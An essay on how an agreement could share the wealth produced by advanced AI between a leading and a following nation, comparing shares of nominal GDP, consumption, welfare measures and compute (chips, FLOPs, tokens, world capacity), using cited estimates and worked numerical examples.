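Most complaints about GDP are less fundamental, and many have remedies. With AI, the obvious example is free services. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites May 2025 figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard plan and some 400 million weekly users. Well over nine in ten users therefore paid nothing, and household consumption in the national accounts did not directly include what they received. Statisticians could value the free version by its cost, by the price of the paid version, or by asking people how much they would accept to give it up, as the GDP-B project does.

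GDP can also miss improvements in quality. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs and keeps the price the same, statisticians should record a fall in the quality-adjusted price and a rise in output, but they often lack the data to do it. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that accountants usually record companies' spending on their own models, datasets and working routines as a running cost, although it is an investment. Productivity then looks poor while companies are building their AI systems, and improves later.

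Home production raises a similar problem. Cooking adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home, so a household robot that replaces restaurant meals would lower measured output. Coyle and Poquiz expect similar effects in medicine and law. If a chatbot accurately tells patients whether they need a doctor, there will be fewer paid appointments, and GDP may fall even though patients do as well or better.

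Better surveys and price indexes can reduce all these errors, though slowly. They would not change the string-quartet result, because in that example statisticians know every price and quantity exactly, nothing is free, and nobody cooks at home.

### How fast AI output is growing

Adjusting for quality greatly changes figures for the AI industry. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated the industry's output in the United States by converting the electricity that data centres use into hours of work by AI chips and multiplying those hours by rental prices. To adjust for quality, they tracked the lowest price at which a customer could buy a given level of performance on standard tests. The price per token fell about 97% a year, but models were also writing longer answers, so the effective price of using AI fell about 94% a year. Each year, a dollar bought roughly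 16 times as much as the year before. For training new models, they used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Growth in spending | | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in computing capacity | | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |
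| AI sector's net output ("AI GDP"), current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI sector's net output, 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

The bottom row is an extreme case of the computers-and-oranges problem. In 2023 dollars, the AI sector of 2025 is about as big as the entire US economy, but in current dollars it is less than 1% of it. The two figures differ so much because prices fell nearly as fast as output rose, as they did for decades in semiconductors.

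These figures depend on bold assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey split compute equally between training and use because hardly any data exist, and they assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed roughly constant. They also acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. Timothy Taylor, who writes the Conversable Economist blog, argues that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and little beyond it, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output does not mean that users get 2,000% more value. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the improvements would have added about 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if they had passed straight through into final goods. Even a quarter of that would be a large error, since the US economy normally grows 2 or 3% a year.

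### Forecasts of measured growth

Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of hundreds. Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) reports that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth over the next few years. ARK Invest, an investment manager, considers 7% growth plausible, and the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions. The lower forecasts usually assume that bottlenecks will limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI takes over all cognitive work, which makes up half of all economic inputs, and total GDP rises by only 19%.

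Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, doubts that GDP would record the gains from even a transformative AI. In *AI Will Not Supercharge GDP* (2025), he calls the hope of a sustained rise in measured growth "probably a delusion". He gives two reasons. First, much economic activity is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both law firms in a case use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage and the public gains nothing. Second, the real benefits of AI will tend to become nearly free. Turner imagines a drug in 2070 that gives everyone a century of perfect health, made in automated factories that run on cheap fusion power. Once its patent expired, it would add almost nothing to world GDP.

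Turner is right that the drug would take up a negligible share of spending, but total growth wouldn't necessarily be slow. People would spend the money they saved on something else, and growth would depend on how quickly the supply of that could rise. Turner also relies on the record of computers and the internet, which never produced a lasting surge in growth. Korinek and McKelvey think that record may be a poor guide. Earlier technologies made workers more productive, so the number of workers limited the gains, but AI may be able to replace workers.

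Trammell has doubts about GDP but finds the case for explosive growth powerful. If robots can make everything, including more robots, and each of *K* robots can produce *A* robots' worth of output a year, total output is *AK*. If people invest a fraction *s* of that output in new robots, both the number of robots and real GDP grow at the rate *sA*. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell treats this as a loose lower limit on how high *A* could eventually go. His central case for a fully automated economy is therefore a growth rate roughly one million to ten million times today's.

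That calculation assumes homothetic preferences, so Trammell's range around it is very wide. He gives a 50% chance that peak growth in a fully automated economy lies between one and twelve orders of magnitude above today's rate, and a 25% chance that it is lower. He also gives a one-in-three chance of a permanent bottleneck, so the chance that growth never rises more than about tenfold is ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔, or a half. The world economy now grows around 3% a year, so his median forecast for the peak is roughly 30%. According to AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same figure, 30% yearly growth in world GDP, to define explosive growth. Trammell's numbers are one economist's judgement, but a drafter who needs a single growth forecast for a treaty will not find a firm one.

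### A percentage of nominal GDP

Sharing out 5% of nominal GDP does not require measuring real growth. The parties add up spending in current money and give the follower 5% of the total, which can buy 5% of everything on sale, whatever goods exist by then and however they came to exist. String quartets, free books and falling token prices do not change this. The Windfall Clause's brackets have the same advantage.

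Drafters must apply the percentage to nominal figures throughout. If the leader promised 5% of the AI sector's output "in constant 2023 dollars" to protect the follower from inflation, the payment for 2025 would be about $1.6 trillion, six times the sector's actual net output that year.

Even nominal GDP depends on accounting rules, which change. Brookings cites research that found that, as of 2003, GDP left out about $800 billion a year of American business spending on intangible assets. Counting all of it would have added $40 billion a year to a 5% claim without anyone producing more. The latest international standard for national accounts, agreed in 2025, treats data as an asset, which will also raise recorded output. An agreement should therefore state whether its percentage applies to GDP under the rules in force at signing or those of each later year.

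### Growth triggers and comparisons with the past

Some terms do need real GDP. For example, an agreement might raise the follower's share from 5% to 10% once world growth reaches 30% a year. Agreeing on such a trigger in advance helps because governments may not be able to legislate as fast as AI changes the economy. In the free-goods economy, where growth is 4%, the trigger would never take effect. In Trammell's automation example, it would apply for 14 years and then lapse, just as production of the old good began to double every year.

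A government could also influence the figure through policy or a change in statistical method. Trammell notes that if scarce natural beaches and historical artefacts were holding back measured growth, banning their rental would make real GDP take off again, although people would be worse off. If the US adopted Korinek and McKelvey's adjustments in full, recorded growth for 2025 would rise by up to 4 percentage points, enough to cross a 5% threshold it would otherwise have missed.

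Trammell suggests a different kind of trigger, with a basic income that starts to scale up only when capital's share of national income passes 80%. That share is a ratio of two sums in current money, so falling prices and new goods do not distort it in the same way. The share would still depend on how accountants divide income between wages and profits, for example when a founder takes pay in shares.

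When terms refer to the position at signing, the parties have to compare output across time, which is difficult. Suppose world spending has risen from 100 to 5,000. To find the gain, the parties must work out what the original 100 would cost at today's prices. The answers can differ widely, as with the two food economies, whose real GDP differed ninefold for identical goods. If measured prices have not changed, the follower's 5% share of the gain is 245, as in the running example. If they have risen ninefold, the original output is worth 900 and the follower's share is 205.

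That difference is tolerable because the gain is so much larger than the starting point. The choice of index matters far more for a fixed sum adjusted for inflation. A promise of 10 a year in constant purchasing power would become 10 under one index and 90 under the other. Similarly, if the follower were guaranteed never to be worse off than at signing, its original output of 20 would become either 20 or 180. It would also be unclear whether either figure meant anything if half the goods the follower could now buy had not existed before.

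### Goods that leave the base

A share of nominal GDP gives the follower no claim on goods that AI makes free. This often does no harm. If medical advice is free everywhere, the follower's citizens get it too, and the follower can spend more of its 5% on things that still have a price. The same holds for a share of a narrower base, such as spending on AI. Between 2023 and 2025, that spending rose sixfold in the US while quality-adjusted output rose more than 500-fold, but 5% of the spending would still have bought 5% of the output from willing sellers.

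The follower loses out when the leader gives things away only at home. Coyle and Poquiz point out that national accounts often value public services by what they cost to provide. Suppose the leader replaces medical care worth 400 with an AI health service that costs 10 to run and is open only to its own citizens. The care then adds 10 to GDP instead of 400, so the follower's 5% share yields 0.5 instead of 20, and the follower's patients cannot use the service. The leader has not broken the agreement or hidden any income. The terms would have to give the follower access to the service, because a percentage of a money total cannot include value that nobody pays for.

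## Consumption and living standards as the unit

Unlike a share of money, a share of what people use can include services that the leader gives away free. Consumption is the part of output that people eat, wear, live in or otherwise use, and most of the rest is investment in machines and buildings. Suppose the leader in the running example invests 4,000 of its 4,750 and consumes 750, while the follower consumes all of its 250. The follower then has 5% of world output but 25% of world consumption.

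The case for dividing consumption is that most people want wealth for the life it buys, and one person can use only so much. A leader could promise everyone excellent food, housing and medical care and still keep the factories, so it may agree to this more readily than to handing over ownership. If the follower is promised a percentage of consumption, however, the leader can shrink the total by investing more. For example, if the follower were entitled to 25% of world consumption and the leader cut its own consumption to 300, the follower's entitlement would drop to 100. A guaranteed level of consumption avoids that problem, and it suits people who care much more about reaching a high level than about their share of the total.

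### Half or nine tenths of a much larger total

Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that a large enough expansion would make most people reason this way. Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 100, which is 200 times what it had. Drexler concludes that with growth that large, securing a substantial share matters more than enlarging it.

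Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. Moving from 50% to 90% of a total *T* then adds ln(0.9*T*) − ln(0.5*T*) = ln 1.8, or 0.59, however large *T* is. The expansion from 0.5 to 500 adds ln 1,000, or 6.9. Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on what a party puts at risk when it tries for more.

Suppose a party that tries to take 90% fails with probability *q*, and that failure leaves it with the 0.5 it started with. The attempt is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*) × ln 1.8 exceeds *q* × ln *T*.

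| Growth of the total | Value of the expansion to a party that keeps half | Value of the step from 50% to 90% | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59% |
| Fiftyfold | 3.9 | 0.59 | 13% |
| Thousandfold | 6.9 | 0.59 | 8% |

Drexler made the same point about risk in a 2018 talk, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, arguing that trying to take everything has a negative expected value. The table supports this if the other side can mount serious resistance, but a leader that thinks it has a 95% chance of success would still do better by trying.

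The result also depends on how fast satisfaction levels off as resources grow. If satisfaction is proportional to resources, the step from 500 to 900 is worth four fifths as much as the whole expansion. If satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm, for example as −1/*c* where *c* is the amount consumed, the step is worth less than a two-thousandth as much as the whole expansion.

Drexler notes that his conclusion rests on judging from today's position. Someone who consumes $100,000 a year would usually care far more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although logarithmic utility counts the two differences as equal. He also stresses that the parties must make a single decision about the whole expansion. If they bargained again at each of ten successive doublings, keeping half would be worth 0.69 each time and moving to 90% would add another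 0.59, so a party would accept up to a 46% risk of failure in every round for the larger share. An agreement that relies on his argument should therefore settle the division early and make it hard to reopen.

His example also starts from equal halves. In the running example, raising the offer from 5% to 20% would reduce the leader's logarithmic gain of 4.1 by 0.17. It would increase the follower's gain of 2.5 by 1.39, which is more than half. The argument therefore gives the leader a good reason to be generous but does little to persuade the follower to stop asking for more.

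### Positional goods

A positional good, such as status or the best site in a city, is one that people value because they have more or better of it than others. Growth cannot give everyone more of these goods. Drexler accepts that wealth ratios might stay as they are, with billionaires building starships while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. He thinks great absolute wealth eases the problem somewhat.

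How much it softens the problem depends on how much people care about rank. Suppose the follower puts a weight of *a* on its share of the world total and 1 − *a* on the amount it has, both in logarithms. With the 5% offer, its output rises 12.5-fold and its share falls to a quarter of its previous level, so it gains as long as *a* is below 0.65. With a 1% offer, its output would rise only 2.5-fold and its share would fall to a twentieth of its previous level, so a fairly ordinary weight of 0.24 would be enough to make it refuse.

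A lower rank can make people's lives worse even if they never compare themselves with anyone, because employers, landlords and possible partners may treat them according to their relative wealth. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which markets tend to split the worst status competitions into many rival hierarchies, so that more people can rank highly somewhere, for example as gardeners or chess players. That may work well for fashions and hobbies, but it would not create more natural beaches, and a state that falls behind in military power cannot choose to be judged on something else.

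### Values that rise in proportion to resources

Some people's wants may never level off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000, or who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others may want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have as many happy people as possible exist. For all of them, 90% of the total is worth 80% more than half of it, however large the total becomes.

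A want that levels off slowly can be too weak to notice today and still account for most spending later. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 100 ln *c* + *h*, where *c* is their own consumption and *h* is what they spend on creating happy lives. The best plan is to consume up to 100 and spend everything beyond that on new lives. With a budget of 100 the person spends nothing on them, with 200 they spend half, and with 5,000 they spend 98%. Forethought expects that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to whichever wants level off most slowly, though these need not be altruistic. Forethought estimates, however, that present-day billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would yield at a 5% return.

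A guaranteed standard of living will therefore satisfy some parties but not others, which leaves room for a bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary values get the Milky Way while those who want the greatest total wellbeing get every other reachable galaxy, and both groups get close to the best future they can imagine.

### A guaranteed basket

The most direct way to write a consumption share is to list the goods and quantities that every person will receive. Inflation and central bank policy don't affect such a basket, and it gets cheaper to supply as AI improves. If the leader promised the follower's people twice everything they use today, supplying it would cost 40, half the leader's current output. After a fiftyfold expansion, if costs had fallen in proportion, it would take less than 1% of the leader's output.

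A fixed basket of goods leaves out goods invented later. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes an example from Trammell and Jones about Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s. He died in 1836 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. A basket drawn up that year could have included any number of horses, but no antibiotics. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, argues that a typical person would rather have enough of the goods on sale in London in 2025 than unlimited amounts of those on sale in 1500.

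If the satisfaction from each kind of good cannot exceed 1, as in the example of goods that become free, a basket with 100 kinds can never provide more than 100, no matter how much of each it contains. If 300 kinds exist by 2050, people outside the scheme can reach 300.

A basket fixed in 2026 might include a car, a smartphone, an AI assistant and a number of medical appointments. By 2050 the assistant could be far worse than free ones, and the basket would not include a new drug that slowed ageing. Quality also changes within each item. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* cites a study that found American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990 after adjusting for quality, compared with 10.3-fold using existing price indexes. In the study's example, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922 and an ornate silk one in 1928. Someone entitled to a gingham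 dress would not have benefited from that improvement, and someone entitled only to "a dress" could have been given the cheapest one.

An agreement could promise the follower every good that most households in the leader's country use, rather than a fixed list. New goods would be covered automatically as they became common, and nobody would need a price index. But the leader would accept an open-ended cost, and the follower would receive goods that suit the leader's tastes.

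### Free public services

An agreement could instead open particular services to everyone. This is cheapest for software, because serving one more user costs little, and each user gets the same quality. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *GDP-B* (2025), the economist Avinash Collis notes that Elon Musk gets the same Google search as everyone else. In the same publication, Brynjolfsson describes how he and his colleagues surveyed 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries to value ten popular digital goods. The total came to $2.5 trillion, and people in poorer countries gained more relative to their incomes.

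But people value some basic goods more than software. In preliminary results from surveys of about 33,000 Americans, Brynjolfsson reports the highest values for electricity and running water at home, followed by hygiene products. Cars, health insurance and internet access also ranked high. All 24 kinds of digital goods in the surveys together were worth about $900 a month to a user, or 18% of average income. An AI tutor or doctor costs the leader little to share, but water and power need pipes, cables and land in the follower's territory. The leader could switch off an AI doctor on its own servers overnight, but it would find that infrastructure harder to take back.

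### Asking people what a service is worth

A third way is to set a target, such as a tenfold rise in the follower's living standards, and leave the leader to choose how to meet it. New goods would then count towards the target. But someone has to measure the rise, and real GDP is unreliable when the mix of goods changes a lot. Economists have developed two other measures.

The GDP-B project (the B stands for benefits) uses surveys. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked Americans who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the proportion of users who would keep access at each price. The area under that curve is the average compensation users would need. Multiplying it by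 the number of users and by 12 gives a yearly total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for a month without AI | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value to users per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total value that users place on generative AI tools reached $183 billion in July 2026, although the average user's valuation had slipped slightly since March. The total for 2026 is about twelve times the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for these tools in 2025.

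The figures are too unstable to serve as a treaty target. About 12% of users refused even $500, and the researchers counted them as if $500 were enough. If those users had needed $1,000, the average would be $60 higher and the yearly total about $255 billion. The fitted curve has such a long tail that raising the ceiling would increase the average without limit. The team has also published very different figures for similar things. Collis put the benefit of generative AI in 2024 at about $50 billion. A few months later, in an article that Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes, he and Brynjolfsson put it at $97 billion. A small survey in December 2024 gave a median of 52 cents a month for all AI tools, while Brynjolfsson reported $25 for ChatGPT alone from surveys that month and the following March.

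People struggle to say whether they would need $1 million or $10 million to give up something essential, so Collis recommends using these surveys to measure changes over time instead of absolute values. The surveys also leave out harm to others, such as political polarisation. Answers depend on the respondent's income, too. The median user would give up Facebook for a month for $57 in Norway and $11 in Romania, which doesn't mean that Norwegians enjoy it five times as much. Trammell considers such surveys a sound way to account for new goods, but he doesn't think they solve the string-quartet problem.

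If money depended on the results, respondents would also have a reason to exaggerate. The Facebook researchers limited this by making some of the offers real. Each participant had a one-in-fifty chance of being selected for a real offer, and about 400 of the 800 people selected accepted payment and had their accounts deactivated. Researchers could not pay people to give up electricity or medicine in the same way.

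### Inferring living standards from the value of life

Trammell and Jones start from the value of a statistical life instead of asking about particular goods. Economists calculate this value from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a small reduction in their risk of death. In an example from Faster, Please!, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job in which one more worker in every 10,000 dies. The value of a statistical life is then $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million.

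Someone who dies loses the satisfaction they expected from the rest of their life, *W*. To turn that into dollars, divide it by *u′*, the satisfaction they would get from one more dollar of spending. The value of a statistical life, *VSL*, is therefore *W*/*u′*, and *W* = *VSL* × *u′*. Nobody can observe *u′* directly, but interest rates reveal how fast it falls. A person who is content with their savings must value a dollar today as much as a dollar plus interest later, so *u′* falls at the interest rate *i* minus the rate ρ at which people discount the future. That gives the growth rate of lifetime satisfaction:

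*g*(*W*) = *g*(*VSL*) + ρ − *i*

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life grew 6.0% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. With an assumed discount rate of 1%, these figures imply that lifetime satisfaction grew 2.3% a year, or roughly sevenfold in total. A second series, which ties the value of life to income, gives a fivefold rise. The usual method of converting consumption into satisfaction gives only a doubling. The value-of-life method uses current-dollar figures, so it needs neither a price index nor a list of goods. It also reflects changes in freedom, health and the environment, as long as they affect how much people value staying alive.

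Small errors in the inputs compound over 84 years, and a change of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the result by a factor of 2.3. Trammell and Jones find that if the right rate is four points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime satisfaction has fallen by more than half since 1940. If people cannot buy annuities, the same method gives a 17-fold rise. In the baseline, all the gain came before 1980, and satisfaction then fell by about a fifth while personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread. That fall may come from the data, since the figures up to 1980 were produced by a different method from the 2024 figure. Trammell worried in his earlier post that little could be learned by extending the series in this way.

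People may also value their lives more highly for reasons unrelated to living standards. Trammell suggests that they may have stopped believing in heaven, or come to see dangerous jobs as riskier. He takes the finding as modest evidence for several explanations, including a real and rapid rise in living standards.

The method has two further problems for an agreement about AI. First, it depends on the interest rate, which central banks influence. If a central bank kept the rate one percentage point higher for 25 years with everything else unchanged, the measured gain would shrink by 22% even though nobody's life had changed. Second, much of the evidence comes from wages in dangerous jobs, and that evidence would disappear if robots did the work. Economists would then have to rely on other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars. Trammell still recommends an improved version of the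 measure for tracking how well off people are, and it may work better as an occasional check on progress than as a formula for payments.

### The follower's gain in consumption

If the follower consumes the same fraction of its output before and after the deal, its consumption rises 12.5-fold, or about 3.6 doublings. On the same assumption, the leader's consumption rises by 5.9 doublings. A split of 5% to 95% looks far less lopsided when measured in doublings of consumption, and the follower's people have good reason to welcome the deal.

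An average can hide how the follower divides the gain at home. If a tenth of its population took the whole gain, average consumption would still rise 12.5-fold, while the other nine-tenths would have no more than before. The GDP-B totals have the same weakness, because a few users who value AI very highly account for most of the value. A target for the median household, or for the poorest tenth, would make it harder for a government to meet the terms by enriching a small group.

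Consumption also does not measure who owns the machines. In the version where the leader invests 4,000 a year, the follower consumes its entire income of 250. If the leader earned a 10% return on one year's investment, its output would grow by 400, more than the follower's income. The follower's share of consumption would stay at 25% as long as the leader reinvested the extra output, and would start to fall once the leader spent it.

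## Compute as the unit

A share of compute would give the follower a claim on some of the machines that produce the new wealth, or at least on some of their computing time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive predicts that compute will be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. If he is right, dividing compute would come close to dividing the economy's main source of income.

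### Altman's slice of a future model

Altman had promoted universal basic income for years, but on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better. Everyone would get a slice of the computing capacity of GPT-7, a model OpenAI had yet to build, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he thought recipients would then own part of the productivity itself.

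TechSpot doubted that many people would want compute instead of a monthly payment. A Slashdot commenter argued that a chatbot supplier has an obvious interest in a guaranteed market, much as the farm lobby likes welfare programmes that buy its products.

The right to resell meets the first complaint, since anyone with no use for compute can sell it. But for everyone who sells, the slice is a cash payment that rises and falls with the rental price of compute. At present that payment would be small. Korinek and McKelvey put US spending on AI compute in 2025 at $219 billion. If Americans divided all of it equally, each would get about $640 a year, and if they divided a tenth of it, each would get $64. The cash experiment that Altman helped fund paid $1,000 a month. Compute could replace an income only if it grew to make up a large part of all spending.

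In July 2025 Altman extended the idea to the whole world in an interview with the podcaster Theo Von. He described a "crazy idea" in which everyone on Earth would receive an equal share of part of the world's AI capacity (eWeek, *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*). "Everybody gets one trillion tokens," he said (quoted in Rude Vulture, *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*), and people could trade them, pool them for projects or sell them. OpenAI's heaviest user gets through about 100 billion tokens a month (Axios, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, 2026), so a trillion would last that user ten months. Altman told Von that he preferred an ownership share to a basic income because it would "compound and get more valuable over time" (quoted in Rajan, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, 2026).

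Asia Business Daily reports that by April 2026 he had told Nicholas Thompson, who runs *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as before. Recipients in the experiment had spent more on food, housing and transport, but there was little sign of better health or wellbeing. Weeks quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" instead.

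Companies have since favoured offering shares. *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026) describes a run of offers in October 2026, when Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit and Elon Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX. Neither company offered computing capacity. One likely reason is that a company can give away shares without giving up any chips, and Altman himself calls the cost of tokens a "huge issue" for customers.

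### The dividend in *AI 2040*

In the AI Futures Project scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. Nations then limit economic growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Under such a system, governments fix the total amount of compute, and companies buy and trade permits for shares of it. The US government pays most of the revenue from compute and robot permits to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, so most depend on the dividend.

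Accounts of the dividend's size differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, has it rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* has it starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Alexander adjusts his figures for extreme deflation, so part of the gap may come from the choice of price index. The growth rates differ more than the 2035 amounts do, since Alexander's figures imply an eightfold rise each year and Benzinga's a 2.8-fold rise each year up to 2035. Both sets describe what would follow if governments carried out the plan, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give something like it a 5–20% chance.

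Alexander explains that the scenario pegs the dividend to compute because most other goods become so cheap that a dollar amount would mean little. Recipients still get money, but the amount is indexed to compute, as many pensions are indexed to consumer prices.

A dividend funded by permit sales can fall short if it is pegged to compute. Suppose the government sells 100 permits at 10 each and pays out the 1,000 it collects. It then raises the cap to 200, and the price falls to 4. Compute has doubled, so the dividend should rise to 2,000, but revenue has dropped to 800. A dividend pegged to revenue avoids the shortfall, but it gives every voter a reason to want whichever cap raises the most money, and that may not be the safest cap.

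Benzinga reports that the US government would pay the roughly 4 billion adults outside the US and China an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. By then an American adult would receive a hundred times as much. Since there are about 270 million American adults, roughly 13% of the combined payments would go abroad that year.

### Four meanings of a compute share

A treaty could promise the follower a specific number of chips. Inspectors can count them, the follower decides which models to run on them, and the leader cannot easily take them back once they are on the follower's soil. The treaty has to specify the type of chip, because later types can do far more computation, and who replaces chips that wear out. The grant grows with hardware progress if each old chip is replaced with the newest type, but not if the chips are delivered only once.

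Alternatively, the treaty could promise operations per second. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, lets the parties add up chips from different makers. But a chip's rated speed overstates its useful work when memory or network links cannot feed it data fast enough, so two fleets with the same rating can perform very differently. A host that owes 5% of a year's operations could also deliver them at night, when its own customers' demand is low, unless the terms reserve 5% of the machines around the clock.

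Output tokens of a named model are closer to a finished service, since the holder needs no engineers and no power station. But the holder gets none of the gains from better software. An example from *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) helps to show this. A company offers a model that writes the code for a website, then finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations. A follower entitled to a fixed number of operations can now have two websites, while one entitled to a fixed number of tokens still has one, and the company keeps the saving. The named model will also age, and if the terms promise "an equivalent successor", the provider will want to judge what counts as equivalent.

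A percentage of world capacity each year is the only one of these claims that keeps pace with the total automatically, but it requires knowing the total. That is easier to estimate because a handful of companies design advanced AI chips and a handful of factories make them. Alexander reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the US and China, working together, could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If inspectors missed the other 1.5%, a follower entitled to 5% would get 4.93%, a smaller error than most of those in GDP. Without that co-operation, the parties would have to rely on sales records and owners' own reports.

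### How quickly a fixed quantity shrinks

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*, November 2026). A fixed grant equal to 5% of capacity at the start of that year would have been 1.1% of the total by the end. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, but the grant's share would shrink quickly even at much lower rates.

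| Yearly growth in world capacity | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| Threefold | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 4.6-fold | 1.1% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

A fixed dollar sum can also lose value, but that depends on the central bank. The follower's chips still do as much work as on the day they arrived, and its share falls only because everyone else has more.

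The grant's money value falls more slowly than its share of capacity. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, US spending on AI compute rose 2.42-fold and capacity rose 3.14-fold, so the average price of a unit of capacity fell about 23%. At that pace, after three years a fixed grant would rent for 46% of its original price, and its share of capacity would have fallen from 5% to 0.16%.

A fixed grant of tokens loses its money value quickly, because the price of a given quality of output has been falling about 97% a year. If that continued, a trillion tokens that cost $1 million today would cost $30,000 next year and $27 in three years. Demand has also grown quickly. More than six years ago, OpenAI's top user used about 100,000 tokens, according to Axios. Today's top user uses that many in under three seconds.

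How much this matters depends on what the follower wants. An AI tutor that satisfies a pupil in 2026 will presumably still teach the same lesson in 2029, and the follower can run that tutor on the chips it was given. A follower that wants to train competitive models, or to defend itself against the leader's systems, needs computing capacity in proportion to the leader's.

Promising the follower a fixed percentage of compute each year keeps its share from shrinking but brings back the commitment problem. To keep the follower at 5% through a year of 4.6-fold growth, the leader has to hand over new capacity equal to 3.6 times the original grant, and an even larger amount the next year. A leader willing to hand over one shipment of chips may not be willing to continue on that scale. If it stops, the follower keeps whatever chips it holds at home, but its share begins to shrink as in the table.

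### Models and electricity

Chips are of little use without a good model to run on them. If the leader keeps its best models to itself, the follower can run open models, which anyone can download, but these trail the best. To train its own, it would need data, skilled staff and a great many chips in one place. The *AI 2040* plan in effect treats compute as insufficient. Alexander writes that, in return for following the rules, other countries get access to the AI models and a share of future AI-generated wealth, as well as data centres on their territory.

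Chips also need power. With its cooling and networking, a modern AI chip draws roughly one to two kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need a steady 100 to 200 megawatts, the output of a small power station. A country with a weak grid might have to build one before it could use the chips. If world capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, chips that sit unused for a year lose 78% of their share of it.

### Whoever runs the servers

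The leader could avoid both problems by keeping the chips at home and letting the follower use them over the internet. Many countries already get their compute this way. Irwin and colleagues describe a "Compute North" of rich states that hold the advanced chips and a "Compute South" that rents from them.

Hosted compute is the easiest benefit to withdraw. It also can't be stored, whereas a follower that saves money can draw on its savings after the payments stop. If the host cuts access for six months, the follower permanently loses those hours of chip time unless the terms require the host to make them up.

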